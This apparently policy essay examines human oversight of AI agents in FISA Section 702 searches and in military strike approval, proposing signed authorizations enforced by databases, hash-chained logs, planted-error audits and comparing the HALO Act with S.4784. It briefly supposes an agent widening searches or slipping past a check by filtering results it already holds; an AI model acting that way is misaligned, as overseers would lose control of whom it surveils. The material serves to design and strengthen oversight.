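Intelligence officials want Congress to restore FISA Section 702, possibly through the annual defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the question was still unsettled on 18 November. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defense bill to restore it and want a court order required before anyone searches the data for an American's private communications. The FBI currently approves these searches internally.

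### One prompt, thousands of searches

A batch job is the closest precedent for a search by an AI agent, since in both cases one instruction starts many searches. But a person writes the list of names for a batch job, and a lawyer can read it before the job runs. An agent may choose each new name from the results of its last search, in which case no complete list exists when it begins.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to investigate a suspect, the suspect's contacts and the contacts' contacts. If each person has 50 contacts and none overlap, the request covers 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 people. With ten search terms per person, the agent would run 25,510 searches, more than three times the FBI's official count for 2024–25. A lawyer who spent ten minutes reviewing each search would need about 4,250 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Nobody would review them all individually, so the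 lawyer would either approve or refuse the whole request.

Approving the whole request at once would have the same weakness as batch jobs. Even at the FBI's recent overall error rate of 1.4 percent, about 360 of those searches would break a rule. If the agent misunderstood which people were relevant, nearly every search could be unjustified.

AI may also do things that current rules don't clearly cover. FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve information. If a language model read every message in a collection and listed the people who seemed suspicious, it might not use a search term. Government lawyers needed an investigation to decide whether choosing a name from a list was a query, so they would probably also disagree about whether this was one.

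Requiring a written justification for a search is useful partly because it makes a person think about the facts first. The FBI has developed Query Assistant, a program that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk, and its developers were exploring machine learning to help users write their justifications. If software wrote them, the justifications could lose much of their value, because a lawyer might approve a well-phrased explanation that no investigator had thought through.

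### Data that the government buys

The FBI's controls on searching for an American by name apply only to Section 702 data. The government can also buy information from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal details. It may not need a warrant, because the company provides the data willingly. An agent could then search the purchased data for the same person without the explanation or lawyer's approval that Section 702 requires.

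Slotkin's bill addresses this fairly well because it applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". The department could still buy the data, but it would need a legal basis specific to a person before using AI to track them with it. The Coons–Reed bill contains the same phrase, but its exception for activities that follow other laws could let the department argue that a lawful purchase is enough. S. 3893, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee, would restrict such purchases, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. Its limits would apply when the data is collected, which is earlier than Slotkin's would.

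### What an authorization would have to cover

Approving every search by an agent is impractical, and approving only the first prompt leaves almost everything to the agent. A workable authorization would resemble a narrow engagement envelope, with limits that the databases enforce. It would have to specify:

- the people the agent may search for, and the facts that justify searching for each of them
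- the databases it may use, including purchased data
- whether it may only retrieve records or also analyze them and build profiles
- the maximum number of searches, and when the permission ends
- who may see the results, and how long the agency may keep them

The databases would check each search against a signed authorization and refuse anything outside it. If the agent found that the suspect often called a woman in Ohio, it could report the number but not search for her until someone separately approved that search. It could not avoid the check by filtering results it already had, because the system would treat filtering by person as a search. Without this rule, the FBI's problem with its filter would recur on a larger scale.

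Engineers could also build into surveillance the decisive moment it lacks. Software could hold the results of many small searches and require a new approval before combining them into a profile of a named person. The approver would know how much the agent had found and could judge whether the original reason still justified combining it. A person would therefore decide at the point where the harm becomes serious, although the searches would already have taken place.

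As with an engagement envelope, an official could still set the limits too broadly, for example by authorizing searches for "anyone connected with the protests". A requirement for facts about each person would prevent that, if someone independent checked it. The people under surveillance are unlikely to find out, so the log would need to go to an auditor or a court that could compare the searches with the permission. Outside review exposed the FBI's improper searches.

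### The agencies' objection

Intelligence agencies argue that such controls can lead to deaths. Several FBI and Justice Department officials were highly concerned that staff now avoid searches they should run and could miss a threat. Requests to search for politicians, journalists and others in the sensitive categories sometimes waited weeks or months for approval. That could be too slow if, for example, a foreign government was trying to recruit a candidate's aide.

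Some searches also protect the person whose name is in them. The FBI reported 786 search terms in 2025 that it used mainly for this purpose, such as identifying the victims of a foreign cyberattack. The Coons–Reed standard of probable cause of a crime would suit such cases poorly, because the victim may not have committed one. A search can also clear someone whose name resembles a terrorist's, sparing them a longer investigation.

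The evidence that ordinary approvals cause serious delay is weaker. FBI staff told the inspector general that lawyers generally handled routine searches for Americans promptly. Since June 2023, one field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners, and its lawyers did not find the work unreasonable. The law also lets staff search before getting approval when there is a threat to life. Between March 2022 and May 2025, the FBI cited an emergency to run batch jobs without prior approval only three times.

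These lawyers approved searches at the pace of human investigators, though. An agent that stopped for a lawyer at every new name would lose much of its speed, which could matter in an emergency. The authorization could include an emergency mode, in which the agent searches for new people immediately but still records every search, stays within a fixed limit and loses access after a few hours unless a lawyer approves more. If the lawyer later found no emergency, the agency could delete the results, although the analysts would already have read them.

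## Testing, records and responsibility

The FBI's improper searches came to light because its systems had logged them and lawyers outside the bureau could compare the logs with a legal standard. An outsider checking a strike would need a similar record and an equally definite standard. The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" isn't definite enough, because two honest auditors could read the same log and disagree about whether the officer had met it.

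### From a phrase to a test

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a way to turn such phrases into rules that software can apply to AI agents. An engineer first rewrites the norm as seven items:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*⟩

Here *a* is whoever acts, *x* is the kind of action, *r* is what the action affects and *φ* is the condition that must hold beforehand. The control's decision, *δ*, might be to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. The evidence it leaves is *ε*, and *o* is the person accountable for it.

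Koch's example is a company whose AI agent buys supplies. The rule "Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" is easy to rewrite as a software check, because the software has the price before it places the order. The evidence would include an approval token, the requester's identity, the time and a log that nobody can alter.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" can't be rewritten until someone specifies the weapon and the mission. Suppose the mission is a series of planned strikes on buildings that software has nominated. One possible translation, with invented numbers, is:

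| Part of the rule | Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The human act | A named officer signs for this exact building | Send nominations with no signature, or with a signature for another building; the system must block them all |
| The information shown | Imagery no more than 7 days old, and the date and source of all other evidence | Supply an older image; the approval button must stay locked |
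| The minimum time | 10 minutes between opening the evidence and approving, though the officer may refuse at once | Try to approve after 9 minutes |
| No answer | The nomination lapses after 4 hours | Leave requests unanswered and cut the link; nothing may fire |
| The record | The system stores the evidence, the decision and the times | Ask an auditor who was not there to reconstruct the decision |

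A tester can check every row without knowing what the officer was thinking. The numbers would make no sense for a ship's gun, which is why the United States has argued for a flexible standard. That is a good reason not to set a fixed figure such as ten minutes in a statute. The department could still set numbers for each weapon and mission before fielding the weapon, when its reviewers already have to decide whether the design allows enough human judgment.

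Schiff's HALO Act would assign some of this work to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who would have to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's ethical principles on AI. One of those principles, adopted in 2020, is that personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The bill doesn't require anyone to do the same for its own standard, the commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control".

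### What resists translation

Koch lists the conditions under which software can enforce a rule while a system is running. The harm should be hard to undo and need to be prevented beforehand, as is true of a strike. The software must observe the relevant facts, apply a clear rule with little social or ethical judgment, and leave clear evidence of the result. Checks on a signature, the age of an image and the time since an officer opened a file all meet these conditions.

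Koch puts proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, among the requirements that engineers can't safely reduce to a fixed rule, along with fairness. No formula determines how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a rocket launcher. Software could require an officer to enter an estimate of civilian deaths and a reason for accepting it before it continues, but it couldn't judge whether the reason was good.

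Under Koch's default, ambiguous decisions with serious effects go to a person. For a military strike, software could ensure that an officer receives the decision with current evidence and enough time to consider it, but the officer would still have to make it.

Koch also warns that translating a broad duty can reduce it to a narrow, misleading substitute. The ten-minute minimum carries this risk because a commander might come to treat meeting it as proof of judgment. Koch illustrates his proposed method with one imaginary company and has not tested it on a weapon or any other working system.

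### What the record must hold

A signature and a time would show that someone approved a strike, but an auditor would need more to assess the approval. A useful record would contain:

- the exact target and weapon or, for an engagement envelope, the area, the duration and the number of strikes allowed
- the officer's identity, signature and authority to approve
- the evidence as it appeared on the screen, with the date and source of each item
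- the AI model and version, its confidence and any warnings
- the rules in force
- when the request arrived, when the officer opened it and decided, and how many others were waiting
- the decision and the reason for it, including for refusals
- what happened afterwards, such as a release, an abort or damage to something else

An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, proposes that units keep a review record of each AI-derived strike. The record would include the model used, its confidence, the material used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. This would help when an ally supplies the model, since the officer approving the strike may know little about how it works. Recording the date of each item would have helped in a case like Minab, where investigators would first ask how old the evidence was.

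A unit that keeps its own log could alter it, but a hash chain makes later changes detectable. For each record *r*ₙ, the software computes a hash, the short fingerprint that also identifies an action for approval, from the record and the previous hash together:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

*H* is the function that computes the fingerprint, and ‖ means that the software joins the two items before applying *H*. If someone alters record 412 in a log of 1,000, hashes 412 through 1,000 no longer match.

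This alone doesn't stop a person who controls the whole log from altering it, because a computer could recompute those 589 hashes in well under a second. So someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash. A unit could send it to an inspector general every hour. If anyone rewrote an older record, the recomputed chain would no longer match the inspector's copy. The hash is a few dozen characters long and doesn't reveal the record, so even a secret operation could send it. The inspector would need a full copy of the original record to learn what it contained.

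A unit could still alter a record before the next hourly hash. It could also leave a strike out or enter false information from the start, which the chain would then preserve. An auditor could look for missing strikes by comparing the log with the munitions inventory. If a unit had used 212 munitions and logged 209 releases, it would have to explain the other three.

No record can prove that an officer thought about the decision. An officer who studies an image for ten minutes without touching the keyboard leaves the same record as one who stares at it for ten minutes while thinking about something else. A written reason is better evidence, though the officer may have pasted it from the previous case.

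### A 99.8 percent approval rate

Auditors can learn more from many decisions than from one. They could compute how often officers refuse, how long they take and what share of planted errors they catch. The refusal rate is the easiest to misread. In this invented example, two units each review 1,000 nominations and refuse two, so both approve 99.8 percent:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations from the software | 2 | 100 |
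| Wrong nominations the officers refuse | 2 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Wrong targets approved | 0 | 98 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 more cases | 48 | 1 |

Unit A has good software and careful officers. Unit B's officers approve almost anything. The approval rate can't distinguish them, but the planted errors can, and they also allow a rough estimate of how many real errors the officers missed. If the officers correctly refused *k* nominations and catch a share *c* of errors, then:

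missed errors ≈ *k* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

For Unit B, *k* is 2 and *c* is 1/50, so the estimate is 98. For Unit A, it is about 0.08, or practically none.

The figure for Unit B is imprecise. Catching 1 of 50 planted errors is consistent with a true catch rate of about 0.4 to 10 percent, so the number of missed errors could be anywhere from 18 to about 500. Fifty planted errors are enough to show that Unit B is careless, but an auditor would need several hundred to measure how careless it is. The estimate also holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones.

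Short review times are more informative than long ones. A median of 20 seconds is strong evidence against careful review, but a median of ten minutes may only show that the software enforces a ten-minute wait. An auditor could also check whether officers take longer on hard cases. An officer who spends 40 seconds each on an isolated barracks and a building beside a school probably isn't examining either.

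Commanders shouldn't turn these measures into quotas. If a unit had to refuse 5 percent of nominations, its officers could meet the quota by refusing some at random.

### The records and incident clauses

The HALO Act and section 1647 of S.4784 would both require records for review after an engagement. Liang's summary left open whether the committee had kept two qualifiers from Kelly's bill, but the text of S.4784 in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that it did. The phrase "when appropriate given system design" applies to supervision, intervention and manual control, and "to the maximum extent practicable" applies to those duties and to the records requirement.

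| | HALO Act | S.4784, section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Target selection data, decision logic, and the actions of operators and the designated commander | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, as far as practicable |
| Stand-alone targeting software | No records required | Records required if the software supports lethal targeting |
| Incident repository | Incidents, failures and unintended behavior | The same, plus near misses |
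| Reports to Congress | Twice a year, including on civilian casualties and how well human oversight worked | Once a year until 2037, on the administration of the section |
| Protected concerns | Safety, privacy, civil liberties and compliance with the act | Reliability and the adequacy of interfaces |

Section 1647's records clause is better for current practice because it covers software such as Maven. The HALO Act would require the department to report to Congress on significant uses of such software but not to keep the records supporting the report. Neither records clause specifies how long the department must keep records or requires a copy to be kept outside the department, though the HALO Act would have officials verify "secure logging" before fielding.

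Section 1647 also exempts supervised systems from its records requirement if they intercept incoming weapons. The exemption would probably cover Patriot, but it doesn't affect the incident repository, where mistakes like Patriot's 2003 shootdowns would still belong.

The near-miss clause covers cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. It could be especially valuable because, if officers reported every wrong nomination they caught, auditors would have the *k* in the formula for missed errors. But a strike on a school that everyone believed was a military building might not fit this category, because the software's choice would match the commander's intent. The department could still report it as an operational incident.

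The whistleblower clauses offer limited protection. S.4784 would let operators report unreliable weapons and poor interfaces "without fear of reprisal", but an officer whose commander demanded an approval every 20 seconds would have to present this as an interface problem to be protected. The HALO Act covers far more people and subjects, but its promise of confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". Schiff presumably meant to avoid shielding wrongdoers. Read literally, though, the clause could remove confidentiality from the people who need it most, those who report unlawful strikes.

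The House has considered a similar program. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft that combines incident reporting, software vulnerability handling and protected disclosure.

### Who would run the tests

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing AI under realistic conditions. Testers must use data that the developers have never seen, including examples unlike those in training. They must also evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions, interpret its decisions, and recognize and react to unexpected behavior. They could measure the last of these by planting errors. After the system is fielded, test organizations must help monitor it and promptly detect changes in the incoming data that could make it less accurate.

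The manual sets no pass mark for the human part of testing, so a program could measure how often operators miss a mistake without having to meet any particular figure. It also doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes language models, because the department considered its test procedures for such systems too immature. Maven's use of Claude would therefore fall outside the manual, but Section 1647 does not exclude generative AI.

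The two bills would add tests, but neither would require testing whether operators have enough time, which matters most here. Under the HALO Act, testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would probably do more for human judgment than most of the bill's longer clauses. Section 1647 would require understandable screens and regular checks that operators can still identify targets manually, but its list of tests doesn't include whether they have time to do so.

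Under S.4784, the director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure that these weapons work against adversaries who adapt, and would order further tests when a weapon's behavior changes substantially. The HALO Act would also have the director's office approve test plans and run the incident repository. The proposed two-thirds budget cut that Liang reports would leave the office less able to do any of this. The services' own test organizations carry out most of the testing, which the department could cite in its defense, but they belong to the services that want the weapons.

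The department could also use S.4784 to argue for moving faster. Section 1647 must not be read as preventing rapid deployment in a crisis or war, and it is worded as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures. The section doesn't specify who decides when the technology is mature.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

The Cove's article imagines an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation at 2:47 a.m. from a model built by an ally. The ally's analysts, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours studying the target, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. No published Australian procedure covers the situation, so the commander invents one. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months.

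If it had gone badly, lawyers might have turned to command responsibility. Articles 86 and 87 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions require commanders to prevent and report breaches by the people under them. Commanders can be responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew of it, or had information that should have revealed it, and did not take feasible steps to stop it.

The doctrine of command responsibility was written for human subordinates. Software can't commit a crime, so if an AI system recommends attacking the wrong building and everyone honestly believes it, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. A commander who had read reports that the system often mistook schools for barracks, and used it anyway, would have a much weaker defense. A good incident repository would therefore make it harder for commanders to plead ignorance. The state can still owe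 compensation when no individual is guilty.

The HALO Act would hold a designated commander accountable no matter how much AI contributed. This would prevent the department from blaming the software, but it wouldn't by itself make a distant general guilty of a mistake the general had no reason to expect.

In practice, when an automated system fails, the blame may fall on a human operator who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator can absorb the blame in a way that protects the system and its makers.

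A civilian case shows how this can happen. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking away from the road, so the blame had some basis. But federal investigators also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly, and the company had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened.

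Records could protect such an operator or make the problem worse, depending on how much detail they include. A minimal log of the Patriot launch that destroyed a US jet in 2003 would make it look as if the officer who gave the order was to blame for shooting down a friendly pilot, while a fuller log would also show the false missile track and the automatic mode that turned his order into a launch.

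The record should therefore include the conditions that other people set, such as the time allowed, the number of requests waiting and the staffing, along with any warning the operator raised. The operator and their lawyer should also be able to see it. A secret record that only the prosecution can use fully exposes the operator more than it protects them. Detailed records could also make officers too cautious, as fear of "FISA jail" reportedly did at the FBI.

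The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, but not for accidents or crimes. Under S.4784, the secretary would model the incident repository on aviation reporting "to the extent practicable", but the bill doesn't include a similar waiver. A waiver for near misses would encourage officers to report approvals they almost got wrong, and investigators could still pursue a strike that killed civilians.

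### Who could enforce the duty

Congress has the most power to enforce a duty of human judgment. Its committees can demand classified records, question officials and withhold money. But the reports that S.4784 and the HALO Act require would come from the department whose conduct they describe, and members who learned of a problem from a classified report couldn't freely discuss it in public.

One section of S.4784 would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress receives a briefing on a laboratory project. That is a model for a stronger approach to reports on autonomous weapons, because Section 1647 imposes no such penalty when one is missing.

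Inspectors general are better suited to examining individual approvals because they have investigators and can read classified files. Congress could require an annual audit of a sample of strike approvals, using a clause like the one in S.4784 that directs the Pentagon's inspector general to finish a review of a Pacific missile range within 150 days of enactment. But an inspector general can only recommend changes. The secretary of defense can also block an investigation of sensitive operations on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. The president can remove an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025.

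Victims have little recourse in civil courts. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because US law bars damages claims that arise from combat. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to decide whether a 1998 missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory had been a mistake, holding that courts can't second-guess such decisions. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret. The Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that American troops can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service.

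Courts have had more influence on surveillance than on strikes, because a special court reviews the Section 702 program in secret and can demand changes, while no comparable court exists for strikes.

Military courts can punish officers who neglect their duties. Precise rules would make this easier, because a prosecutor could readily prove that an officer approved a target without opening the evidence. But the easiest person to convict would be the operator who broke the rule, and the commander who set a pace that made the rule almost impossible to follow might never be charged. To hold that commander responsible, the rules would also have to limit how many approvals anyone may demand in a shift, and the log would have to record who demanded them.
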